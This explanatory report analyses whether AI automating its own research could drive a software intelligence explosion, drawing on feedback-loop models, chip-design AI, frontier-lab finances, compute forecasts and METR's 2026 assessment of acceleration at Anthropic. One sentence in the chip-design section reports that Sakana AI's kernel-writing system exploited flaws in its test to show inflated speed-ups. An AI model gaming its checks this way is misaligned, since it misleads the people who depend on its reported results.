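Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate the possible outcomes with a toy model in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). In the model, AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and progress consists of writing papers. At first the chips can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can then run two researchers. The pace of progress after that depends on how many papers each further doubling takes.

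| | Each doubling takes 3 times as many papers | 2 times as many | 1.5 times as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 2 papers, 2 months | 2 papers, 2 months | 2 papers, 2 months |
| Second | 6 papers, 3 months | 4 papers, 2 months | 3 papers, 1.5 months |
| Third | 18 papers, 4.5 months | 8 papers, 2 months | 4.5 papers, 1.1 months |
| Return to research | 0.63 | 1 | 1.7 |
| Growth | Fading | Steady | Accelerating |

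Research gets harder in all three columns. Growth accelerates in the last one because the number of AI researchers doubles each time efficiency doubles, while the work needed for the next doubling rises by only 50%. If that pattern continued, efficiency would become infinite after eight months, so the model must stop being realistic before then.

In this model, doubling efficiency always doubles research effort. The last two terms of the condition therefore multiply to 1, and growth accelerates whenever the return to research is above 1. This simplification is reasonable for a company whose AI does all the research and needs little compute for experiments. The requirement is stricter if experiments matter. Suppose compute makes up two thirds of research costs, which suggests that it also accounts for two thirds of research effort. Doubling the AI workforce then raises research effort by only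 about 26%, and the return has to exceed 3, unless better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for experiments.

### Estimates of the return

The finding that ideas are getting harder to find is weaker evidence against a self-sustaining software loop than it sounds, because the figures for computer chips imply a high return on research effort. Chip density doubled every two years for roughly 43 years, or about 21 times, while the number of researchers grew 18-fold, which is only about four doublings. Density therefore doubled about five times for each doubling of the research workforce. Moore's law needed ever more people because chips couldn't do the research. If better chips had increased research effort in proportion, progress would have accelerated enormously.

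The main source for algorithms is *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho. Forethought reports their central estimates and adds a few of its own.

| Field | Return to research | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Reinforcement learning, by training data needed | 1.6 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | Erdil and colleagues |
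| Computer chess | 0.8 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Boolean satisfiability | 3.5 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Algorithms in general | 4 | Forethought |
| AI chips, 2006–2022 | 5 | Davidson |
| Computer hardware, long run | 7 | Davidson |

(Linear programming finds the best plan under a set of limits, such as the cheapest delivery schedule. Boolean satisfiability programs look for a way to make a logical formula true.)

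Even the image recognition estimate has a range of 0.8 to 2.4, so it doesn't rule out fading growth. The figure for algorithms in general is even less reliable. It comes from dividing a typical 28% yearly gain in efficiency by about 7% yearly growth in American programming jobs and computer science degrees, which are a poor measure of how many people were working on those algorithms.

Forethought starts from the AI estimates and adjusts them upwards. Training efficiency leaves out gains from post-training and from running models faster, and counting these might raise the estimated return by up to a factor of two. It also leaves out new abilities that older systems would have lacked however efficient they became, and counting those might raise the estimate by another factor of two. This gives a range of about 1 to 4. Both adjustments are guesses, and some of the extra progress presumably took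 extra researchers, who should then be counted too.

The range falls to about 0.5 to 2 if the number of chips stops growing. Past researchers had more compute every year, so some of the progress credited to them may have come from more and larger experiments. Suppose, for example, that efficiency triples in a year while the number of researchers doubles and experimental compute quadruples. Counting only the researchers gives a return of 1.6. Counting compute as two thirds of research effort lowers the return to 0.95, which takes it below the threshold.

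### The 2026 calibration

AI doesn't yet do all the research, so a return above 1 isn't enough to show that progress sustains itself today. Cunningham and colleagues try to estimate the whole condition for self-sustaining progress with current AI systems.

They take the return to research to be 1. In their calculation, algorithmic efficiency, research staff and experimental compute each grow threefold a year. The staff figure is at the top of the two- to threefold range they cite. They leave out inference compute for research because they think its share of spending was still small.

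In a regression across models, each 2.7-fold increase in training compute is associated with a rise of about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the measure of capability used here, or about 4.5 points per doubling. Assuming that better algorithms help as much as more compute, a 2.7-fold increase in algorithmic efficiency would also raise the score by about 6.5 points.

The remaining term is how much research effort responds to capability, and there is almost no direct evidence on it. With the other two terms at 1 and 6.5, it has to exceed 1 / 6.5, or about 0.15, for the loop to sustain itself. One extra ECI point would therefore have to raise research effort by about 15%. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 is one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to it raised the company's research effort by 15%.

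For comparison, Cunningham and colleagues use the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported with Claude Mythos Preview. They assume no uplift in February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and spread the gain over the 16 ECI points between that model and Opus 4.8. This works out to about 9% per point, since 1.09^16 is roughly 4. Reaching the threshold would have required about a twelvefold uplift.

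They conclude that the feedback is probably too weak at present to sustain acceleration, though it seems to be getting stronger. In a note for METR, two of them call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft.

The 9% is probably too high as an average, because staff tend to overestimate their own uplift and because research effort also depends on experimental compute. If people account for a third of research effort and experimental compute for the rest, a fourfold gain in people's output raises total effort only about 1.6-fold, or 3% per point.

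However, an average over 16 points may not show a recent rise. Suppose the uplift grew from nothing to 1.5-fold over the first ten points, and from 1.5-fold to fourfold over the last six. The average is still 9%, but each of the last six points added about 16% (on the logarithmic scale that the threshold uses), which is just enough to meet the condition. Cunningham and colleagues expect the response to rise in this way, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

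Their paper also gives a way to estimate the response from spending. If a company divides its budget efficiently, the response equals γ × S, where S is the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers and γ is the value of one ECI point relative to running more copies. Estimates based on a 2023 study put γ between 0.15 and 0.3, so a model that scores one point higher is worth about 15% to 30% more copies of the old one.

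Even with the higher γ, a company would have to spend half its research budget on running AI researchers to reach the threshold, and with the lower γ it would have to spend the whole budget. A response of 9% per point would require roughly 30% to 60% of the budget, which looks high for 2026. Perhaps the fourfold uplift is exaggerated, or capability has become more valuable for research than the 2023 study implies. Companies may also be spending less on AI researchers than would be worthwhile, in which case the formula doesn't apply.

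### How easily the verdict changes

The threshold depends on several numbers that earlier sections showed to be uncertain. Only the first row of the next table comes from the paper. The other rows apply its formula to different values.

| Assumption | Return to research | ECI points per 2.7-fold compute | Extra research effort needed per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 1 | 6.5 | 15% |
| Efficiency grows 10-fold a year | 2.1 | 6.5 | 7% |
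| Efficiency grows 10-fold a year, with a slope that fits the index | 2.1 | 4.4 | 11% |
| Efficiency grows 1.6-fold a year | 0.43 | 6.5 | 36% |
| Staff grow 2.5-fold and compute 4-fold a year | 0.89 | 6.5 | 17% |

The second row uses Ho's best guess for all stages of training together. If efficiency grows tenfold a year while research effort still grows threefold, the return is ln 10 / ln 3, or about 2.1. The threshold falls to about 7%, so 9% per point is now more than enough for the loop to sustain itself. The loop would become self-sustaining at an efficiency gain of about sevenfold a year, which is well within the range of published estimates.

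But the efficiency gain and the slope aren't independent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150, so the best scores rose about 17 points a year. A slope of 6.5 predicts about that rise if compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold. If efficiency grew tenfold, the same slope would predict about 25 points a year, far more than the index shows. A slope of about 4.4 would match the observed rise with tenfold efficiency growth, and the threshold would then be 11%. On these numbers the original conclusion still holds, but only narrowly.

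Other corrections raise the threshold too. For GPT-2-level training, efficiency measured in operations grew only about 1.6-fold a year, which would put the threshold at 36%. Faster growth in research effort also raises the threshold, because it means the same progress took more work. The last row assumes that compute makes up two thirds of research effort and grows fourfold a year, as OpenAI's total compute did. It leaves out the recent surge in AI inference for research, which would lower the return further unless algorithmic progress has also sped up.

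The slope may be too high for this purpose, because algorithms that help only at large scale would raise capability less than more compute does. A regression across models can also overstate the effect of compute, since newer models tend to have better algorithms as well as more compute.

### One company or the whole field

The calibration uses Anthropic's uplift as if one company's loop were closed, but AI companies also learn from one another. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, includes this in a model built around a "reproduction number", much like the average number of people whom each infected person infects in an epidemic. For a single company, it is

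χ × a / σ

Here, a is how much a gain in AI capability could raise later research productivity, χ is the fraction of that benefit that survives testing, review and training to reach the next model, and σ is the rate at which further progress gets harder. If the number is above 1, a small gain leads to a larger one in the next development cycle, while below 1 the effect fades.

Suppose two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.7 from their own work, and each gets another 0.4 from the other's published methods, shared software and departing staff. Neither would sustain acceleration alone, but with the other's contribution each reaches 1.1. Secrecy between companies could therefore weaken the loop even if each automates its own research.

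Burtsev also separates the speed of progress from its tendency to feed on itself. In his basic model, a company that hires more researchers or buys more chips makes faster progress without changing its reproduction number, so fast progress is weak evidence of a self-sustaining loop. A company can also pass the threshold unnoticed, because gains grow slowly at first when the reproduction number is just above 1. A lack of visible acceleration is therefore only weak evidence that the loop isn't self-sustaining. He doesn't estimate the real reproduction number, which would take measurements over several generations of models.

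### Why an acceleration might stop

A ceiling on what algorithms can achieve would eventually end any acceleration on a fixed set of chips. In one of Burtsev's examples, the difficulty of progress is inversely proportional to the remaining distance to the ceiling. With his illustrative settings and an assumed constant feedback strength of 5, the reproduction number starts at 2.5, falls to 1 when capability is 60% of the way to the ceiling, and is 0.5 at 80%. Beyond the 60% point, progress continues, but gains no longer reproduce themselves. A new approach to AI could raise the ceiling and restart the process.

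Nobody knows how far away the ceiling is. Forethought suspects it lies well above the first AI systems able to do all AI research. Humans are probably just the first species on Earth able to do science, not the most intelligent one possible. Training those AI systems will also probably have taken orders of magnitude more computation than a human brain uses while growing up. The comparison suggests that much more efficient learning is possible, but it doesn't show that researchers would find it quickly or that it would run well on existing chips.

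**Parts of the work that AI can't improve** can stop an acceleration long before algorithms reach a ceiling. In the earlier example of a training method with two necessary processes, AI helped with only one. When both use the same amount of compute, making that process 1% more efficient raises overall efficiency by 0.5%. Once it is ten times as efficient, another 1% adds only 0.09%. The feedback weakens by the same proportion, so a loop that was strong enough to sustain itself at the start may no longer be.

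**Narrow skills** could let algorithms improve faster and faster without much effect outside AI research. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capability needed to improve algorithms from the broad capability that makes AI useful in the wider economy. Only the narrow kind has to feed back into research. An AI system might become very good at speeding up training code, where a computer can check each attempt, but remain mediocre at running a business or choosing a promising research field.

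Whether broad capability also accelerates depends on how much each efficiency gain improves it. Suppose algorithmic efficiency starts growing twice as fast, but a 1% gain now raises broad capability by 0.2% instead of 0.4%. Broad capability then grows no faster than before. This could happen if broad skills depend on data that better algorithms can't supply.

However, a "narrow" acceleration could still transform some important fields, because mathematics and programming are also easy to check. A system that searches only for higher benchmark scores might also discover a method that learns from much less data, which would help with almost everything. Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. In their note for METR, two of them add that none of the reasons for an early stop is overwhelming, so they can't rule out a long and rapid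 acceleration.

### How large and fast it could be

Even growth that is slowing down could be fast for a while. Forethought imagines that when AI first takes over all AI research, software efficiency doubles in a month. With a return of 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the one before, but efficiency still rises about 30-fold in ten months. With a return of 3, each doubling takes 63% as long as the one before, so the next three take 19, 12 and 7.6 days.

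Forethought's own range for fixed chips is 0.5 to 2, so a return of 3 is above it. At 0.5, the burst of progress is modest: efficiency rises eightfold in seven months, and the next doubling takes another eight months. At 2, the formula gives unlimited doublings within about three and a half months, so only some other limit could stop progress.

Training time limits how fast the loop can run, since a company can't release a new generation every few days if each takes two months to train. Forethought argues that companies could use some of the efficiency gains to shorten their training runs. If training became 30 times more efficient, for example, a run could take a third of the time and still use ten times as much effective compute. Forethought expects training time to delay an acceleration rather than prevent it.

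The length of the cycle also matters in Burtsev's model, because a gain can't multiply by more than its reproduction number in each cycle, however much research a company does. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a six-month cycle, a gain can grow at most 1.5-fold every six months. More AI researchers wouldn't help unless they also shortened the cycle or strengthened the feedback.

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Thomas Houlden use a model that combines the initial speed-up when AI takes over the research, the return to research, and the distance to the ceiling. They guess there is about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten would. A year of progress means a year at recent rates, including the gains from more compute, although all the progress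 in their scenario comes from software.

At the earlier estimate of 15-fold yearly growth in effective compute, three years of progress is a 3,375-fold gain, or nearly 12 doublings. With a return of exactly 1, efficiency would grow at a steady rate, and doubling every month would produce that gain in a year. Davidson and Houlden's three-year case could therefore occur without further acceleration if the initial speed-up were large enough.

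Their odds assume that AI has already automated the research. Forecasters who didn't make that assumption gave lower odds in an August 2025 METR study, which Cunningham and colleagues cite. The median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent forecasting record) gave 8%.

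## The slower loops through chip design and investment

The chip technology loop improves the chips that the software loop runs on, and the investment loop pays for more of them. Both are slower than the software loop.

### AI in chip design

Engineers design a chip by writing code that describes what it should do, which software then turns into circuits. They then decide where each part goes on the silicon and how to wire the parts together, checking for errors at every stage. AI can help with all of these steps.

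The best-known example is placement. *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2021) presented a Google system, later named AlphaChip, that places a chip's larger components, mostly blocks of memory, on a grid one at a time. A simpler method then fills in the small circuits around them, and a program scores the layout by its estimated wire length and crowding. AlphaChip learns from these scores by trial and error. Google first trained it on parts of earlier chips so that it wouldn't have to start from scratch on each new one.

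*A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (2021) claimed that AlphaChip took less than six hours to match or beat layouts that took engineers months. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* (2024) reports that AlphaChip laid out 10 blocks of the TPU v5e and 25 of the later v6e. In the v6e, the wires in AlphaChip's layouts were on average 6.2% shorter than in the engineers' layouts. Shorter wires reduce power use and signal delay, but this doesn't mean the chip is 6.2% faster.

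Other researchers doubted the results. In *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) rebuilt parts of the method that Google hadn't published, and mostly got worse layouts from it than from human experts or commercial software. Simulated annealing, a decades-old technique that makes random changes and mostly keeps the improvements, also did better in most of their tests. Igor Markov, who worked for the chip-design software company Synopsys, argued in *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (2024) that the original paper left out too much to support its claims.

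Goldie, Mirhoseini and Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024). They objected that Cheng's team hadn't trained the system on earlier chips, had used far less computing power, and had stopped training too early. They also said the test chips were out of date.

The missing training is a serious flaw, because learning from earlier chips is the main point of the method. But Google's best evidence comes from confidential chip designs, so outsiders can't check it. *Nature* reviewed the original paper after the complaints and let it stand with an addendum. Google's continued use of AlphaChip shows that the layouts are good enough to manufacture, but not that they are better than what the best commercial software would produce.

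AI has also improved small circuits. Nvidia's *Designing Arithmetic Circuits with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes circuits for adding numbers that are 25% smaller than those from leading commercial software and just as fast. The Hopper generation of chips contains nearly 13,000 circuits designed this way, though each is a tiny part of the chip. AlphaEvolve, the Google DeepMind system that made a Gemini training routine faster, removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit for a future TPU. Google DeepMind acknowledged that its ordinary design software found the same saving later in the design process.

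In October 2025, OpenAI's Greg Brockman said that the company's models had greatly reduced the area of some components in the chip it was designing with Broadcom. He thought human designers could have found the same improvements, but might have needed another month. OpenAI gave no measurements. Goldie and Mirhoseini founded Ricursive Intelligence the same year to automate more of the design process.

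Automating verification, the search for design errors, would be more valuable, since an error found after manufacturing can delay a chip by months. In a 2024 Siemens survey, only 14% of chip projects produced a fully working chip on the first attempt. On a benchmark of chip-design tasks that Nvidia researchers published in 2025, the best models wrote correct code on the first attempt no more than 34% of the time, and verification was among the hardest tasks. Newer models probably do better.

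AI can also write *kernels*, the low-level programs that carry out operations such as matrix multiplication on a chip. Faster kernels run on chips that are already installed, so they help immediately and their benefits belong to the software loop. They also need careful testing. In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced 10- to 100-fold speed-ups from an AI system that wrote kernels, but had to correct its claims because the system had exploited flaws in the test.

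### The wait for new chips

OpenAI's chip project gives an idea of how long one turn of the chip technology loop takes. OpenAI and Broadcom had been working together for about 18 months when they announced the project in October 2025. They planned to start installing the chips in the second half of 2026 and finish by the end of 2029. Even on schedule, the first useful computation would come more than two years after the work began.

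Suppose one cycle of the loop takes 30 months, 18 for design and 12 for manufacturing and installation. If AI halves the design time, the cycle still takes 21 months, so the loop runs only 1.4 times as fast. Even if design took no time, the cycle would take 12 months.

AI could also make each generation of chips better instead of making it arrive sooner. The high past returns to hardware research, around 5 to 7 in the estimates above, suggest that this loop could be powerful if AI did the research. However, much past progress came from smaller transistors and better manufacturing, which require physical experiments. Better placement and smaller adders don't replace that work, and gains of a few percent in one design step are far below the 30% to 50% that chips already improve each year.

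A better design also has to spread through the stock of chips, which happens quickly now because sales are growing fast. If the computing power sold grows 2.5-fold a year, the latest year's chips provide about 60% of the stock's computing power. If sales were flat and chips lasted five years, the latest year's chips would provide only 20%. Growth in investment therefore also speeds up the chip technology loop.

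### Who pays for the computing

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, and its filings show how the investment loop works at a frontier company. The annual and half-year figures in this table come from Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*, and the third-quarter figures come from Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). The last column is calculated from the other two.

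| Period | Revenue | Operating loss | Share of operating costs covered by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $0.39 billion | $2.98 billion | 11% |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | $8.06 billion | 36% |
| First half of 2026 | $16.29 billion | $0.69 billion | 96% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $16.96 billion | $0.57 billion | 97% |

In the first half of 2025, revenue covered half of Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure, and investors paid for the rest. A year later, the bill had nearly quadrupled to $8.95 billion, but revenue had grown 14-fold to almost twice the bill, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*.

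The company's net loss for the first half of 2026 looks much worse, at $80.7 billion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). But $72.4 billion of it came from instruments such as notes that investors can exchange for shares. Their value rose with Anthropic's, and accounting rules treat the increase as a loss even though the company spent no cash.

Customers now pay for nearly all of Anthropic's operating costs, but its planned growth requires far more money. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO* puts the company's purchase commitments and leases at about $900.9 billion, almost all for compute and infrastructure. About $70.7 billion of this was due within a year of 30 September. Anthropic's annualized revenue was $81 billion in October. If revenue stayed at that level, those payments would take 87% of it.

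Investors can cover the gap for a while. The share sale, which included a private sale to Google, Nvidia and other technology companies, raised $107.3 billion. Some of that went to Anthropic's founders for shares they sold, and the company received about $105 billion before fees, enough for roughly 18 months of payments at that rate. Most of the remaining commitments fall due later, and Anthropic can meet them only if its revenue keeps growing or investors provide more money.

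Anthropic's suppliers also advance money by building data centres before Anthropic pays to use them, and some also invest in the company. Daily Sabah reports that Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and agreed to invest up to $20 billion more, while Anthropic had committed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon. Part of Amazon's investment can thus return to it as revenue. The chips and data centres are real, but if customers want less AI than expected, Amazon could lose money on its Anthropic shares and its data centres at the same time.

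The suppliers in turn depend on lenders and investors. Anthropic warned in its filing that it might receive computing capacity late, at a higher price or not at all if the suppliers could no longer get financing. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* reports that technology shares fell worldwide amid worries about debt-funded AI spending, and that some investors cut their valuation of Anthropic from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week. A few weeks later, Anthropic's shares sold for more than the company had first proposed and rose about 38% on their first day.

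One company's revenue growth also overstates the loop's strength across the field, because some of the new revenue may come from rivals. Todd estimates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that OpenAI's revenue had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic's 10-fold. Combined revenue at the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. The combined figures better indicate how much more computing the field can buy.

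Extra revenue also buys less computing if it drives up the price. Todd argues that the rent for a chip should move towards the value of the work that AI can do on it. He puts the rent of an H100 at about $2 an hour and estimates that the chip can run about ten AI workers at the level of GPT-5. If such workers could do office jobs that pay $50 an hour, companies would be willing to pay much more for the chip. Higher rents would encourage suppliers to build more data centres, but building takes time, so at first much of the extra money would go into higher prices.

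### How weak loops combine

A software loop too weak to sustain acceleration by itself may still contribute to it if other loops are running at the same time. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model how such loops combine. Progress in one field of research makes researchers in other fields more productive, and higher economic output pays for more research. In the model, growth becomes explosive, meaning that the growth rate keeps rising, if these effects together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas.

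A simplified example with two fields, software and chips, shows why. Suppose AI does all the research in both, and 10% more AI research eventually makes software 6% more efficient. The same chips can then do 6% more research, which makes software another 3.6% more efficient, and so on, with each gain smaller than the last. Now suppose that 10% more research also makes chips 6% faster. This loop would also fade by itself, but when both run together, the two 6% gains allow about 12% more research in the next round.

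| Round | Extra research, software loop only | Extra research, both loops |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 6% | 12% |
| 3 | 3.6% | 14.4% |
| 4 | 2.2% | 17.3% |
| 5 | 1.3% | 20.7% |

(Adding the percentages is accurate only for small gains, because the gains really multiply.)

In the terms used earlier, each field has a return to research of 0.6, which is below the threshold of 1, but together they reach 1.2. The investment loop can also raise the total above 1. If the two returns were 0.4 each, their sum of 0.8 would be too low. But if 10% more AI research also brought in enough money to buy 3% more chips, that would add 0.3 and bring the total to 1.1.

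AI may not need to do much of the research outside software to lift the feedback loop above the threshold. Suppose chip research has a return of 7, the highest of the earlier estimates, and AI does 5% of it. Then 10% more AI research raises the total effort by about 0.5%, which makes chips about 3.5% better. The chip loop therefore contributes 0.35, enough to lift a software loop of 0.7 above the threshold.

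Davidson and colleagues find something similar in what they call a simple simulation, based on trends in AI progress. When AI does all software research and 5% of the research in other sectors, growth reaches a singularity within six years, meaning that the equations give an infinite value. They also find that bottlenecks don't prevent this if AI takes over further tasks fast enough, but nobody knows how fast AI will take over chip research and manufacturing.

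The condition shows whether growth accelerates, but the delays determine how soon the acceleration would be noticeable. With a total return of 1.2, the extra research would grow by 44% a year if both loops in the table took six months per round, but by only about 12% a year if software took six months and chips took three years. A slow chip loop can therefore push the system over the threshold and still leave the acceleration very gradual.

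Before this model appeared, Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* gave informal odds that each loop could sustain acceleration by itself. The odds were about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production, in which AI helps to make more chips. Production is easier to sustain in one respect, because a second factory can double output without any new discovery. The loops most likely to keep accelerating are therefore the slowest. These odds are judgements and assume that AI can already do the research.

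Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), written for the funder Open Philanthropy, had already combined these loops in a year-by-year simulation. In the simulation, more effective compute allows AI to do a larger share of the tasks in the economy and in research. This raises output and speeds up progress in both software and hardware, and investors spend more as AI becomes more useful. These changes increase effective compute the following year.

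Davidson's central estimate was that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. Cunningham and colleagues describe the framework as an early formal model of this process. It has many uncertain inputs, so it is hard to tell which ones affect the result most. The 2026 paper reduces the question to a single condition, which makes this easier, but someone still has to estimate the strength of each link.

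### When compute grows more slowly

The investment loop can also run in reverse. If investors pay for less computing, models improve more slowly, revenue falls short of expectations, and investors have less reason to pay for the next expansion. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* estimates the first part of this process, the effect of slower compute growth on the growth of METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks that AI can complete.

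The forecast follows a simple rule:

future horizon growth = future compute growth × (past horizon growth / past compute growth)

Growth here means the growth rate on a logarithmic scale. The rule assumes that algorithmic progress comes only from experimental compute, so the software loop can't sustain an acceleration on a fixed stock of chips. It also assumes that training and experimental compute keep the same shares of the total, and that each 1% increase in effective compute always lengthens the horizon by the same percentage.

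Whitfill, Snodin and Becker tested the last assumption on two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, training compute varied while the algorithms stayed much the same. Ten times the compute gave a horizon about 2.8 times as long. A single slope fitted both families fairly well, although the gains seemed to shrink for the largest models. The team doesn't consider this evidence decisive.

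For future compute, the team used OpenAI's spending plans up to 2030, as reported in September 2025, and assumed that computing would keep getting cheaper at its past rate. Under these plans, compute grows at about its usual pace until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. AI then reaches a 50% success rate on tasks that take a person a month in 2033, rather than in 2029 as it would have on the old trend. It reaches an 80% success rate on such tasks seven years later than on the old trend.

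The delays are longer for harder goals because more of the progress must happen after the slowdown begins. Suppose the horizon doubles every 7 months before the slowdown and every 14 months afterwards. A goal four doublings away when the slowdown begins arrives 28 months late, and one eight doublings away arrives 56 months late.

Adding human researchers to the model hardly changes the result, since halving compute growth still reduces horizon growth by about 45%, compared with 50% in the basic version. Diminishing gains from compute have a much larger effect. If the levelling off among the largest models is real, the delay for week-long tasks at a 50% success rate grows from two years to seven.

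The exact dates are already questionable. In the spring of 2026, Todd put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, at 14 hours for 50% success. A month of work is about 167 hours, or 3.6 doublings away. If the horizon doubles every seven months, AI would reach month-long tasks around March 2028, before a slowdown starting that year could delay it much. The slowdown would still affect longer tasks. OpenAI's spending plans may also have changed since 2025.

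METR's own paper on the trend, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), expected a milder effect. It predicted that limits on compute would slow the growth of time horizons somewhat, but that companies would partly make up for this by investing more in algorithms. It also expected AI to do a substantial part of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours, which would speed up progress again. The assumptions behind the forecast based on OpenAI's plans rule out such offsetting gains.

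The forecast may also be too optimistic, because it treats spending as fixed in advance. If slower progress discouraged investors, compute would grow even more slowly than planned and the delays would lengthen. Falling chip rents would partly offset this, since laboratories that could still raise money would get more compute per dollar.

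## Whether AI progress has sped up, and how much is due to AI

Public models began to improve faster in 2024, before AI was doing much AI research. According to Epoch AI, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of roughly 8 points a year. The rate has barely changed since. With data up to September 2026, Epoch AI puts it at about 14 points a year since September 2024.

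In April 2026, Epoch AI tested whether progress had accelerated on four measures of capability. It fitted several curves to past results, including a straight line and a curve that keeps getting steeper, and checked how well each predicted results not used in the fit. Three of the four showed strong evidence of acceleration: the index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and a combination of mathematics benchmarks. Reasoning models seemed to be the cause. A new technique like this can raise the growth rate even if AI did none of the research, so the 2024 speed-up is weak evidence about the software loop.

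The first hint of a second speed-up came from Anthropic. The company calculates its own version of the index, the AECI, from about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. It links this data to Epoch AI's public data, but *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of the method, explains that the links are too sparse to compare AECI scores directly with public ones. To look for acceleration, Anthropic fits one straight line to the earlier models and another to the later ones, then divides the later slope by the earlier one.

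Anthropic calculated that its best models up to Claude Opus 4.6 had gained about 13.6 AECI points a year. Claude Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above that trend, which put it five months ahead. But Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable model released later, was only about 1 point above the trend. Todd thought it was too early to tell whether progress had sped up, because Mythos was a single data point and might have benefited from extra training compute.

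A jump and a lasting acceleration look alike at first. Later models should follow a higher line parallel to the old one after a jump, but keep pulling further above the old line if the acceleration lasts. Telling the two apart required more models, and by the autumn Anthropic had several unreleased ones.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR staff studied Anthropic's research from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published their findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Anthropic gave them data on pretraining, reinforcement learning and the training compute used for each, along with benchmark scores for internal models and forecasts for a future one. They also interviewed the company's staff and saw its own analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work.

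METR had data on three recent unreleased models and one from 2022. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR calls the recent ones Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and that their training ended in July, August to September, and September to October, respectively.

With these models included, Anthropic's AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The match with the 90% rise Epoch AI found in 2024 is a coincidence, since that rise concerns a different index and an earlier date. Chan and Huamani quote the finding in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* as Anthropic having made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025.

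METR's judgement is slightly less precise than the statistical result. Most of the staff on the project believe that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times, and they are less sure what the speed-up means for broader, less clearly defined tasks. Some team members disagreed with each other.

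The finding was unexpected. METR had thought a large acceleration unlikely because research gets harder and progress depends heavily on compute, so speeding up that much would require some other input to grow remarkably fast. Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

The result depends heavily on unreleased models. Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at public models could see a jump at Mythos but otherwise no change in the rate of progress. He thinks the internal models rule out that reading. They would also help explain why Epoch AI's public trend looks steady, since a company's public models lag behind its internal ones. The trend for the whole field also depends on several companies, while METR's finding concerns only one.

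### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. Training compute may have kept growing quickly, but that would only have sustained the earlier pace of progress.

That leaves AI assistance and other causes, such as new ideas, better data or a better-run company. METR thinks these other causes probably played a large part when progress first sped up in late 2025, and that AI's share has grown since. This fits Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, which shows Claude leading less than 1% of the company's research as late as February 2026, although AI can speed up research considerably without leading it.

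METR estimated that by October AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), but METR stresses that this number is very uncertain. If the estimate is right, AI accounts for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase in pace, from 1 to 1.9. Without AI, Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before October 2025, rather than 1.9 times.

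METR also took the interviews and surveys to suggest that AI use had doubled the pace of capability progress. Staff said AI mostly assists researchers and rarely contributes on its own, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

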